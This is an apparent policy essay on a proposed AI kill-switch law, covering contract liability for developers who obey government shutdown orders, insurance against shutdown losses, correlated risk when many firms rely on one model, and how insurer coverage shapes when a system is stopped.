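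The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't say whether a developer that obeys a government order to stop a system still owes its customers for breaking their contracts. Protecting the developer from those claims would be fairer, unless its own negligence made the order necessary. Businesses can address such questions in their contracts before Congress acts. TechTarget reports that some are already adding terms similar to a kill switch to their contracts with AI suppliers. The two sides could also agree on notice, refunds and access to an older model.

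### What insurance could add

Insurance could pay customers faster than a lawsuit and help a developer meet claims that would otherwise bankrupt it. Insurers could also charge lower premiums to firms that test their switches and fallbacks. Insured firms may take less care, but insurers can reduce that problem by not covering the first few hours of each stop.

The larger difficulty is that many customers may stop at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the firms stop independently, claims will average about $10 million a year and rarely exceed $20 million. If they all use the same model and stop together, the insurer has a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of $1 billion in claims. Average claims are the same, but the insurer needs far more capital. It could limit how many customers of one model it covers, or governments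 could share the largest losses, though taxpayers would then bear part of the developers' risk.

Insurance policies may also exclude shutdowns that a government orders. During the pandemic, many American businesses filed claims for losses from compulsory closures, and courts mostly sided with insurers because the policies required physical damage to property. A firm that relies on AI should check whether its policy covers an official shutdown as well as a technical failure.

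An insurer that covered both the harm from a rogue system and the losses from stopping it would have a reason to weigh the two properly. If it paid half of each, its break-even probability would be the same as society's. An insurer that covered only the harm would press its clients to stop too early, and one that covered only the losses from stopping would press them to wait.
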